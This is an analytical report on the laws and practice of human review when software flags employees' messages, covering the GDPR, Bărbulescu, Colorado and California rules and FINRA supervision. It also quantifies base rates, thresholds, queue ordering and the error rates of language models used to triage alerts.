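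Failing the test has lighter consequences in Britain than in the EU. An employer whose reviewers fail it may usually still make the decision, but must tell the employee about it, allow them to respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The stricter rules still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, trade union membership or sexual orientation. Staff chats often contain such information, so an employer that disciplines someone over messages about a sick colleague could come under the stricter rules without having planned for it.

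In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh up a system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely, to consider other relevant factors, and to have the authority and competence to go against it. Its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers is mainly about whether employers should be monitoring at all. Under it, employers should tell workers what they monitor and why, choose the least intrusive means that achieves the purpose, and assess the impact in advance where the risk to workers is likely to be high.

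### Human reading as an intrusion

Human review protects the sender under data protection law, but it can also intrude on the private life and correspondence that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v Romania*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him.

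By eleven votes to six, the judges held that the Romanian courts had not protected him adequately. They set out what national courts should examine in such cases:

- whether the employer told the employee in advance that it might monitor messages, and what kind of monitoring this would be;
- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
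- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what consequences followed for the employee, and whether the employer used the results for the purpose it had stated;
- whether there were adequate safeguards, above all that the employer could not read the content unless it had warned the employee of that possibility.

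The judgment binds states, so an employee can't sue a private employer in Strasbourg, but national courts across Europe apply its criteria to employers. The criteria limit who may read a message and how much of it, but they don't measure how well a reviewer judges it.

This is in tension with the GDPR's requirement that a reviewer consider all the relevant data. To judge whether a harsh sentence was a threat or a joke between friends, the reviewer has to read the rest of the conversation, including parts that are private. A sensible compromise is for the reviewer to start with the flagged message and open the wider thread only when inclined to uphold the flag, or when the message makes no sense without it. It also helps to keep the team of reviewers small and to warn staff that people, not just software, may read their messages. In Germany, an employer with a works council, the elected body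 that represents staff, needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour, so the council can negotiate over who reads what.

### Couriers, drivers and other platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 contains the most detailed European rules on human review at work, but it covers only digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and food delivery apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If a state misses the deadline, a courier generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company.

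Under the directive, a platform may use software to flag a courier's messages to customers, but a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the courier's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the courier asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. The AI Act does not protect reviewers from being punished for clearing flags. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions, with the participation of workers' representatives.

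The directive bars platforms from processing personal data about private conversations, including exchanges between couriers or with their representatives. Platforms therefore may not scan these messages, so the problem of poor human review does not arise. Ordinary employers face no such ban, even if their software does the same thing.

### California: a reviewer who takes the system out of scope

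The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but two states have rules on automated decisions that apply from 1 January 2027. California's rules cover larger businesses, roughly those with revenue above $28 million or the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, and they include decisions to dismiss workers. They apply only if the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

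An employer whose reviewers meet this test owes employees none of the notices, opt-outs or appeals that California's rules otherwise require. Komsitsky, Whinder and Hill Smith (2026), in *Workplace AI*, note that human involvement affects coverage in a similar way under the GDPR and its British counterpart, but not under the EU AI Act. An employer with staff in Los Angeles and Frankfurt may find that human review exempts it from duties in Los Angeles but is itself required in Frankfurt. California's approach gives firms an incentive to train their reviewers, but also to overstate what those reviewers do.

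### Colorado: review after the decision

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act, which had never taken effect, with a narrower law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data to produce outputs such as scores, classifications or recommendations, if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, for instance about someone's job. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The definition doesn't require the software to learn or infer anything, so a plain lexicon could count, although it most likely falls outside the EU AI Act.

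The exceptions remove some message monitoring from the law's scope. Consequential decisions do not include activities relating to technologies for fraud prevention, cybersecurity or anti-money-laundering controls. A bank that searches emails for fraud therefore has a good argument that the law does not apply, but an employer that dismisses someone over a harassment flag has hardly any argument for this.

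After an adverse outcome, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it. The employee can then request meaningful human review and reconsideration, to the extent commercially reasonable. The Colorado General Assembly defined this review in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the system's purpose, its material limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the output. In message review, "primary evidence" would seem to mean the email itself rather than a score or summary of it.

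It is hard to prove that a reviewer did not default to the software. In an interim draft of October 2026, Colorado's Department of Law proposed presuming that an output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw that output about the person and the decision was consistent with it, unless the employer showed otherwise. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives the example of a tool that scores candidates for promotion. The presumption would apply even if the manager also interviewed every candidate and read their files.

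Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion on independent grounds would trigger the presumption, so the presumption would apply more often the more accurate the tool was. The criticism is fair where people would look at every case anyway, as with candidates for promotion, but it is much weaker for flagged messages. Nobody would have opened Dana's email without the flag, so the software affected the outcome even if the reviewer then judged the email independently. Upholding a flag means agreeing with it, so the presumption would cover every dismissal that follows from an upheld flag.

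Employers could rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, such as an independent review of substantial information. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which accompanied the first draft in August, suggested, among other evidence, a judgment that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the tool's output. A message reviewer can't quite do this, because they see the message only after the tool has flagged it. But the firm could hide the score and the highlighting until the reviewer has written down a first view.

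Crenshaw also argued that the statute requires only a trained person with the authority to override the output. This leaves out the conditions about primary evidence and not defaulting to the output, the ones a careless employer would struggle to meet.

Business groups and the state also disagreed about how independent the reviewer should be. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026), under the August draft the reviewer should, where feasible, be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, argues in its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) for defining review by competence and authority instead of organisational separation. SIFMA has a point about specialist work, since the only people who understand a trading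 desk's slang may sit close to it. But a subordinate asked to reverse a boss's decision has authority only on paper, and the Amsterdam judges' doubts about Uber suggest that this does not always convince a court.

The Department of Law adopted its final rules on 19 November 2026, and employers should check whether these kept the presumption and the wording on independence from the drafts. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable must give specific evidence for that claim. Under the rules, the relevant factors include the cost of review, the potential harm to the person and the availability of qualified staff.

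Elon Musk's AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court, which may delay enforcement. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the law, which would give it until about 17 December. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and may not do so until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. If xAI files, the law could take effect on 1 January but remain unenforceable for some time.

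### The Meta lawsuit

A lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook, centers on a similar dispute about who really made the decisions. Meta announced in May 2026 that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six current and former employees sued in July. They allege that internal AI systems scored and ranked staff on data that included keystrokes, emails and documents, without accounting for time on protected leave, and that the scores helped decide who lost their jobs. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* (2026) reports that Meta denies this and attributes the decisions to "human business leaders".

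The judge has not decided whether these allegations are true. On 17 July he refused to halt the layoffs because, as Mint's *Meta layoffs* reports, the workers had not shown that losing their jobs was an irreparable harm. According to the workers, he left open the possibility of changing his mind if evidence emerged about whether and how Meta used AI. The claims rest on discrimination and leave laws, so the case will not settle what counts as meaningful review. Arbitrators will hear the merits of each claim individually and in confidence, so the public may never learn what the human leaders looked at.

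### Brokers: when reading counts as review

American brokers have had a duty of human review for decades, and their regulator, FINRA, has been more practical about it than most. Its Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, but the system does not have to catch everything. FINRA's *Supervision of Electronic Communications* (Regulatory Notice 07-59, 2007) explains what this means for messages. It predates language models, but most of it still applies.

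FINRA accepts that a firm may review only some of the messages its lexicon flags, provided the system stays effective and the firm's written policies give the rationale. A firm that leaves flagged messages unread for lack of staff does not meet this condition just because it could have written a rationale. FINRA also suggests that firms look for a lexicon that can skip standard disclaimers, so by that advice the footer of Dana's email should not have reached a reviewer.

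FINRA sets no percentage for the random reviews that firms should consider adding to a weak lexicon. The sample has to be reasonable for the firm's size, business and customers, and it can be larger for an employee with a disciplinary record. Random review is worth more than the notice's modest wording suggests, because someone trying to evade a lexicon can avoid the words on it. But for a broker with European staff, random sampling means reading messages that gave no cause for suspicion, which is harder to justify under the *Bărbulescu* criteria than reading flagged ones. The broker has a legitimate reason to monitor if a rule requires supervision, but it still needs to warn staff and keep the sample proportionate.

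Under the notice, reviewers also need enough knowledge, experience and training, and the firm should be able to demonstrate this, for example through licences, years in the industry or familiarity with its products. Firms should tell reviewers what issues to look for and what content is acceptable. If a supervisor delegates the reading, the procedures must include a way to escalate regulatory issues to the supervisor or another department. If a branch has shown specific problems, compliance staff should consider re-reading messages that line supervisors have already reviewed.

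Nobody may review their own messages unless the firm is so small that it has no reasonable alternative. Rule 3110 also bars supervisors from reporting to the people they supervise or having those people set their pay, again with an exception for small firms. Brokers are therefore already subject to a requirement similar to the organisational separation that SIFMA opposed in Colorado.

Each review must leave a record of who did it, which message they reviewed, when, and what steps they took if they found a significant regulatory issue. FINRA adds that "merely opening the communication will not be deemed a sufficient review", but it does not define what more a reviewer must do, and the required record is unlikely to reveal a failure to do it. If a reviewer clears 400 messages in an hour, the log lists only the reviewer's name, the date and the messages, because there were no issues to follow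 up. A firm that wants to show that its reviewers read what they cleared has to record more than the minimum. Firms that could not show this have faced enforcement in later cases.

### Generative AI in supervision

FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. According to its annual oversight report of December 2025 (FINRA, 2025), if a firm relies on generative AI in its supervisory system, its procedures "may consider the integrity, reliability and accuracy of the AI model". FINRA also suggests testing the model, storing prompts and outputs, tracking which version was in use at the time, and having people regularly check the outputs for errors and bias. The report creates no new requirements, so skipping these steps does not in itself break a rule, but it will make it harder for a firm to argue that its system was reasonably designed.

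Model versions matter for review because a language model can change between two reviews of similar messages. If a firm can't tell which version cleared a harmful email, it can't find the other emails that version cleared.

According to the same report, FINRA's member firms use generative AI most often to summarise long texts and extract information from them. In surveillance, this would give a reviewer a paragraph about a two-hour chat instead of the chat itself. FINRA has not ruled specifically on whether reading the summary counts as reviewing the communication. Merely opening a message does not count as review, so clearing a flag based on a summary, without opening the message, should not count either. Using summaries to decide which chats to read first is easier to defend.

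### Market abuse in Europe

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, firms that professionally arrange or execute trades must have effective systems to detect and report suspicious orders and transactions. The UK kept these rules in its own law when it left the EU. The duty concerns trades, but banks commonly monitor messages too, because a chat often shows whether a well-timed trade was based on a tip. Separate EU rules require investment firms to record conversations about client orders and to monitor those records periodically, in proportion to the risk.

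The regulation's detailed 2016 standards require "an appropriate level of human analysis" in detecting suspicious trades. Software may raise the alerts, but firms can't rely on it alone. The standards don't define an appropriate level. They require firms to train the staff involved and to keep records of their analysis, and of their reasons for reporting or not reporting a case, for five years.

FINRA's minimum record does not include reasons for not reporting. An American broker that clears a flagged email need only show who cleared it and when, whereas a European bank that examines a suspicious trade and decides not to report it must be able to explain that decision years later. The European rule does not cover every message a bank's lexicon flags, and explaining why each harmless footer was cleared would waste effort. But for flags that a reviewer examined closely before clearing, the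 European rule is a better model than the American one.

### What each law demands of the reviewer

The table omits *Bărbulescu* because that judgment limits how much an employer may read and sets no test for the person reading. "Not specified" means the law leaves the point to the firm, though a court may still ask about it.

| Law | Authority | Competence | Information | Independence | Record |
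|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Can change the decision | Required; Uber failed to show it | All relevant data | Not specified | No set form, but the employer must be able to prove the check was real |
| UK rules since 2026, with the regulator's guidance | Can go against the recommendation | Required | The recommendation and other relevant factors | Not specified | No set form |
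| Platform Work Directive | Can override; a human takes suspensions and terminations | Competence and training | Enough to explain the decision | Protection from dismissal or discipline for doing the job | Written reasons to the worker |
| California | Can make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Not specified in the test | Not specified in the test |
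| Colorado | Can approve, modify or override | Training | Primary evidence; the system's purpose, limits and main factors | Must not default to the output; the August draft added separation where feasible | Three years |
| FINRA | Supervisor responsible; delegates need an escalation route | Knowledge, experience and training that the firm can demonstrate | The message and the issues to look for | No review of one's own messages, except in very small firms | Reviewer, message, date, steps on significant issues |
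| EU and UK market-abuse rules | Not specified | Training | Enough for human analysis of orders and trades | Not specified | Five years, with reasons for reporting or not reporting |

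## Deciding how many messages reach a reviewer

None of these laws limits how many messages one reviewer may receive. The employer sets that number, often unintentionally, because adding a word to the lexicon or lowering a classifier's threshold flags more messages and leaves reviewers less time for each one.

At a hypothetical brokerage, staff send and receive 1,000,000 messages a month, of which 100 break a rule. The firm's lexicon flags 5,000 messages, including 60 of the 100 that break a rule, so precision is 1.2% and recall is 60%. At two minutes per message, reading the flagged messages takes about 167 hours, roughly a full working month for one person.

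Suppose a good reviewer upholds 80% of the correct flags and clears 98% of the false ones. The reviewer then upholds 48 correct flags, but also about 99 (2%) of the 4,940 false ones. Two in three upheld flags are therefore mistaken, even though the reviewer judged nearly 98% of the messages correctly.

### Why rare misconduct makes most flags false

The cause is the base rate. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a paper on using language models to detect hidden intentions in other models' answers, gives the formula:

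precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The invented lexicon's false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is only 0.49%. But because 999,900 messages are harmless and only 100 are real problems, it wrongly flags about 4,900 messages and correctly flags 60.

The same formula shows how a model can do well in a test and still produce mostly false flags in use. In that paper, GPT-4.1 reached 82% precision in one category when half the test cases were real instances of it. If only 5% were real, the formula would give about 19%, and at the brokerage's base rate of 0.01%, about one flag in 2,200 would be correct. FinTech Global's *AI supervision*, which relays the views of the monitoring vendor Theta Lake, warns buyers about vendors who test on such half-and-half sets. It also says the base rate of misconduct in corporate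 messages is often below 0.01%. That figure is a vendor's estimate, and checking it would require reading a great many unflagged messages.

If a classifier replaces the lexicon, flagging 500 messages and still catching 60 real problems, precision rises to 12% and the reading takes about 17 hours. The same reviewer again upholds 48 real problems but wrongly upholds only about 9 of the 440 false flags, so about one in six upheld flags is mistaken, down from two in three. This assumes the reviewer is equally accurate with both queues, which is doubtful when one contains almost nothing but false flags. Each tool also leaves 40 real problems unflagged.

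### Wording and pruning the lexicon

The easiest improvement is usually to stop flagging boilerplate. If 2,000 of the 5,000 flags come from the standard email footer, setting the software to skip that text saves 67 hours of review a month and keeps reviewers from wrongly upholding about 40 flags on harmless messages. FINRA suggests doing this for disclaimers.

Removing a noisy match also loses lucky catches such as Dana's email, which reached a reviewer only because of its footer. The firm should therefore ask which phrases would have caught the real problem. "Make up the difference" would have caught Dana's promise, though it would also flag a colleague settling a lunch bill. Requiring two ideas close together, such as "make up" within a few words of "loss" or "drops", reduces false alarms further but misses more variations in wording.

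Firms can also remove terms with a low yield, the share of a term's flags that reviewers uphold. But if a term produces 50 flags and its true precision is the lexicon's average of 1.2%, there is a 55% chance that none of the 50 is a real problem. Deleting every term with no upheld flags would therefore remove many that are no worse than the rest. Yield also depends on reviewers' decisions. If they keep clearing messages like Dana's after a glance at the footer, "guarantee" will look useless partly because of their mistakes. Before deleting a term, a firm can run the shorter lexicon over messages its reviewers have already upheld to see which would no longer be flagged, although this only protects against the kinds of problems the firm has found before.

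Language models follow a written rule instead of a word list, and the wording of that rule can also affect how many messages they flag. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Replacing bare labels with detailed rules and their rationale reduced over-flagging and brought the models closer to human annotators. A workplace policy should therefore probably include a paragraph explaining that blunt criticism of someone's work is not harassment, rather than just the word "harassment".

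A better tool can improve both precision and recall. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) compared methods for finding passwords in half a million emails from the energy company Enron. Conventional leak-prevention software found slightly more than 300 at just under 70% precision, while a language model found over 600 at more than 95%. These gains may not carry over to violations that are harder to define than passwords, such as improper promises to customers.

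### Setting the threshold

The table continues the invented example with the same reviewer and a classifier set at three thresholds. "Missed in the end" is the number of problems the classifier never flagged plus the number the reviewer wrongly cleared.

| Tool | Flags | Real problems flagged | Hours | Rightly upheld | Wrongly upheld | Missed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | 5,000 | 60 | 167 | 48 | 99 | 52 |
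| Classifier, high threshold | 100 | 35 | 3 | 28 | 1 | 72 |
| Classifier, middle threshold | 500 | 60 | 17 | 48 | 9 | 52 |
| Classifier, low threshold | 5,000 | 85 | 167 | 68 | 98 | 32 |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low finds 20 more real problems. It also takes 150 more hours of review, or 7.5 hours per extra problem, and wrongly puts about 89 more people under suspicion. Whether that is worth it depends on the rule being enforced. A firm looking for insider dealing might well accept it, but hardly any firm would do so to enforce a policy on swearing.

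An employer could first set the recall it needs for each policy, meaning the share of real problems the tool must flag, and then find the reviewers or the better tool that this requires. It is tempting to start from the number of reviewers and raise the threshold until the queue fits, but this hides the decision about how many problems to miss, because the missed ones appear in no report. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses language models to measure how much rule-breaking content its users see. Pinterest sets a minimum recall, then tunes the model for the fewest false positives. It concentrates on false positives because, when one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

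Some tools give a firm little control over how many messages reach a reviewer. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) re-analysed a comparison of tools for finding the documents a company must hand over in a lawsuit. The classifiers ranked every document, so a firm could stop when further reading turned up too few relevant ones. The generative AI tool offered only two workable cut-offs, one strict and one liberal, and no principled way to choose between them. Cormack and Grossman developed some of the competing classifier methods, so they have a stake in the result, but a buyer can easily check how many settings a product has.

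They also cite older tests on 569,034 emails in which between 0.3% and 1.5% were relevant. Precision ranged from 67% to 88% and recall from 69% to 87%. So a low base rate does not always mean that 99% of the queue is irrelevant, but even 0.3% is thirty times the brokerage's base rate.

### Which flags to read first

When a reviewer doesn't have time to read every flag, the reading order determines which flags go unread. Suppose the brokerage's reviewer has 100 hours, enough for 3,000 of the lexicon's 5,000 flags. Reading in order of arrival would cover about 36 of the 60 real problems. If a risk score placed 54 of them in the first 3,000, reading in order of risk would leave 6 unread instead of about 24.

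The estimated value of a review, which also counts how serious an error is and whether a reviewer could fix it, is a better measure than risk alone. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) simulated reviewers who could check only 20% of a system's answers. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value both left about 60% of the wrong answers unchecked, compared with 80% for random order. But ranking by review value did much better than risk alone on a second score of what remained after review (0.72 against 0.88, where lower is better). For messages, this would mean putting a probable threat ahead of a near-certain breach of the rule on email signatures.

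How long a message waits for review also matters, because its harm can grow in the meantime. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) reports that Meta ranks posts for human review by predicted severity, expected views and review time. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the views a post gathers while it waits as the harm from delay. Private emails don't gather views, but Dana's customer may hold on to a falling investment because of the promise, and a harassed colleague may receive another message tomorrow. An indiscreet joke from last month does about the same damage whenever a reviewer reads it.

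*Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes varied habits among volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit. Some worked newest first and others oldest first, some started with the easy cases, and some put reports from people ahead of those from software. Putting people's reports first is worth copying, because a colleague who complains about a message has usually read it.

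If reviewers read flags strictly in ranked order, they never reach the lowest-ranked ones, so nobody learns whether the score was wrong about them. Spending a small share of reviewers' time, perhaps a tenth, on random picks from the bottom of the queue would fix this. Ranking by the sender's record instead of the message's content also brings back the profiling problem under the EU AI Act.

A flag that shows where the suspected problem is can do more than order the queue. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated staff checking American food-benefit cases before payment. Ranking whole cases by risk cost about seven times as much as having AI point out specific discrepancies and ranking those by risk. But the simulation assumed that 80% of the AI's flags were right and that checking one took half as long as checking a whole category. At 12% precision,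 let alone 1.2%, much of that advantage would disappear. Dana's email also shows how a flag can direct the reviewer to the wrong line.

### Random samples of unflagged messages

Random sampling is a weak way to find the 40 problems the lexicon never flags. A 0.5% sample of the 995,000 unflagged messages is 4,975 messages, which doubles the reviewer's workload. On average, the sample contains 0.2 of the missed problems, so the firm would find one about every five months.

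Finding no problems in a sample of that size is also weak evidence, because reviewers could still have missed about 600. Random reading does offer some deterrence and a chance of catching something nobody thought to put in the lexicon.

Pinterest's method finds more missed problems in the same reading time. Dobi and colleagues draw more of the sample from content that a model scores as risky, then correct for this by weighting each item by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose 30 of the brokerage's 40 missed problems lie in the riskiest tenth of unflagged messages, and the firm takes four-fifths of its sample from there. It would expect to find about 1.2 missed problems a month, six times as many as before. Each one found in the risky tenth stands for 25 like it, and each one found elsewhere stands for 900. A single find in the low-risk group would therefore greatly inflate the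 estimate, which is why Pinterest monitors how uneven its weights are. Every message also needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out problems in messages the model scores as safe.

### Language models that close flags

A more drastic way to shorten the queue is to let a language model read each flagged message first and close the flags it considers false. Suppose a model closes 90% of the brokerage's false flags and wrongly closes 5% of the real ones. The reviewer then receives about 550 messages instead of 5,000, and upholds flags on about 46 real problems and 10 harmless messages. The firm loses two or three real problems but saves nearly 150 hours and avoids about 89 mistaken findings. If the model wrongly closed 40% of the real flags, the reviewer would uphold only 29 real problems.

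Recent research has measured both error rates, though not on workplace messages. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested three models on alerts that a bank customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list. The models sent 31% to 98% fewer innocent customers on for investigation than a fixed rule that compared birth dates, but wrongly cleared 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people whose alerts they saw. At first the models passed a test that allowed them to miss at most two percentage points more listed people than the rule did. Huyut then found that 21 of the invented customers had faulty birth dates. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody and no model passed. Huyut recommends using such models only after a fixed date check, and sending every case where the name is in doubt to a person.

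Security alerts proved much harder. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave 1,247 alerts to language-model agents that could search a company's logs. Five common agent designs missed 40% to 70% of the alerts that came from a real attack. The agents often took an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong. They also searched no harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though a closed alert gets no further review. Asking an agent to review its own decision made results worse. In one design, the agent corrected 16 errors and introduced 79.

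Tsegai and colleagues then built a design in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to send it to a person. The design missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. However, 18% of the alerts came from attacks, and nearly all of those came from two detection rules, so the sample had a higher share of real cases and less variety than a message queue.

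The difference in task probably explains much of the gap between these results. An agent can settle a sanctions alert by comparing two records against a written policy, but an attack alert requires it to find out what else was happening. Messages include both kinds. A footer match needs no investigation, while "same arrangement as last time?" makes no sense without the earlier messages. Evidence from money-laundering alerts is consistent with this. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a model working from the alert alone had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.41, worse than older statistical methods. With retrieved evidence and checks on its reasoning, it scored 0.62.

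Employers can also restrict when a model may close a flag. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a rule let the model close a security alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and its risk estimate was below 0.9. The rule kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that the model had closed without it, but added 4.6 false alerts a day. After further training with rewards for correct verdicts, another model closed more false alerts but also more real ones, even when the penalty for closing a real attack was five times as high.

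People also miss things, so the AI should not be compared with a perfect reviewer. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports that two human teams and two runs of GPT-5.4 sorted research abstracts about equally well, each finding 82% to 83% of the relevant ones. The study still recommends human supervision over letting the model exclude records alone.

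### Whether a model defers to the first tool

A second check adds little if it copies the first. People show automation bias, and language models show a similar bias, but its strength depends on what the first tool reports.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. A false note that a safety check was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. A false note that a check was missing did much less harm, because the models looked for the check and found it. Telling models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model and less for another.

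If this carries over to messages, a model would scrutinise a lexicon's flag fairly well but could be misled by reassuring notes. For example, the label "match is in standard disclaimer" on Dana's email would be true, but it could lead the model to close the flag without reading the promise above the disclaimer.

Earlier verdicts given without reasons seem to pull a model's judgment in either direction. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed models an earlier judgment before asking for their own. On company data that people had labelled, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of the corrections the model would otherwise have made and turned 10% of its correct answers into wrong ones. In related scoring tests, seven of eight models moved their scores towards a low earlier score. The eight included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which newer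 models have since replaced, so the size of the effect may have changed.

The two studies may differ because a model can check a claim about a line of code, but a label gives it nothing to check. Given both results, the safer design is to show the model the message, its context and the rule, and to withhold the first tool's score and explanation until the model has answered.

### What is lost when nobody reads the closed flags

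1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026), a survey of banks' monitoring teams, asks whether having people oversee such a tool "simply moves the bottleneck". In the invented example it doesn't, because the reviewer's queue shrinks by almost 90%. Reviewers would become the bottleneck again only if the firm made them re-read everything the model had closed.

When people read every flag, their decisions show how often the lexicon is right. If a model closes most flags and nobody reads any of those, the firm can't tell the model's wrong closures from its correct ones. If the firm later retrains its tools on reviewers' decisions, the training data will contain only the messages the model let through. The firm will also have no record of human judgment on the messages the model closed, which would be awkward for a broker that must show a regulator it reviewed them.

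Reading some closed flags is therefore worth the time, and it is much more productive than sampling unflagged messages. With the good model above, about 3 of the roughly 4,450 closed flags are real problems, which is about 17 times the rate among unflagged messages. With the model that wrongly closes 40%, there are 24. Reading a sample of 500 takes 17 hours and would turn up an average of 0.3 real problems with the good model and nearly 3 with the bad one, so it would usually expose the bad model.

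Closing flags without human review also has a privacy benefit. When software closes a false flag, no colleague reads a harmless private message, and in Europe that counts in the employer's favour when a court weighs the intrusion. The argument is strongest for obvious false matches, such as those triggered by footers, where a human reviewer would add nothing.

### What the industry's figures count

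The most common claim about monitoring is that over 90% of flags are false. A-Team Insight's *AI and the Operational Reality of e-Comms Surveillance* traces this claim to interviews at 16 financial firms, commissioned by Saifr, a vendor of AI monitoring. Many managers estimated the share in the high 90s, and some put it at 99%. By the same measure, 98.8% of the invented lexicon's flags are false.

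The 95% false-positive figure is probably about right, since almost any lexicon would produce a similar one when misconduct is this rare. It is less clear what counts as a true flag. Saifr's *Top 3 challenges driving AI adoption in electronic communications surveillance* reports that one global bank gets 7,000 alerts from 5.5 million messages, which A-Team Insight describes as a daily volume. If 95% of those alerts were false, 350 a day would be true flags, or nearly 90,000 a year. One bank's staff surely don't break the rules that often, so the true flags must include many messages that merely deserved a second look.

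In a version of 1LoD's survey co-sponsored by the vendor MCO, 93% of banks call false positives a high or medium challenge. The survey's percentages suggest a sample of about 27 banks, and they measure how serious banks consider the problem, not how often alerts are wrong. A more useful figure is one bank's estimate that an institution like itself might see 650,000 alerts on written messages a year. Reviewing them would take about 13 full-time people at two minutes per alert, and more than 30 at five minutes. Four in five banks in the survey have 20 or fewer people reviewing such alerts daily, and 1LoD infers that banks rely heavily on filtering and sampling to cope.

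Smaller firms may face a different problem. ThinkAdvisor's *4 issues hurting mobile comms compliance* (2025) reports a survey in which compliance teams spent an average of 308 hours a year monitoring mobile messages, about six hours a week. Only 27% of the teams got false alerts every day.

Claims about savings from AI need more care. A-Team Insight describes a firm that cut its alerts from about 900,000 to 16,000 by tuning a language model, and FinTech Global's *Why legacy surveillance tools are failing compliance teams* repeats the figure alongside more typical cuts of 30% to 40%. Neither account gives the number of real problems among the roughly 884,000 eliminated alerts. Several people interviewed for Saifr's own study doubted that vendors' AI worked as advertised. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Is Cutting Financial Risk Management Costs* (2026) reports that 1LoD research commissioned by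 another vendor, Shield, found no meaningful improvement in false positives since 2024.

The legal software company Relativity advertises a 98% cut in review hours in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*. The claim comes from the comparison that the law firm Redgrave ran on 45,004 documents from opioid painkiller litigation, and that Cormack and Grossman re-analysed. Cameron predicted in *Gen AI TAR* that every vendor would soon have the main results on its slides. The AI found 88% of the relevant documents, while a classifier working with a team of 24 reviewers found 64%.

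The 88% includes every document the AI picked, whereas the 64% includes only documents that the classifier picked and a reviewer then confirmed. The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert whose judgments served as the answer key considered relevant, so no software whose picks they checked could have scored much higher than 64%. When Cormack and Grossman counted both tools the same way, the classifier found 97% and the AI 88% before review, and 64% and 60% after it. An employer can be misled in the same way if it compares a vendor's recall, measured when messages are flagged, with the results of its present system, measured after people have cleared some of the real problems.

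## Whether reviewers reject false flags

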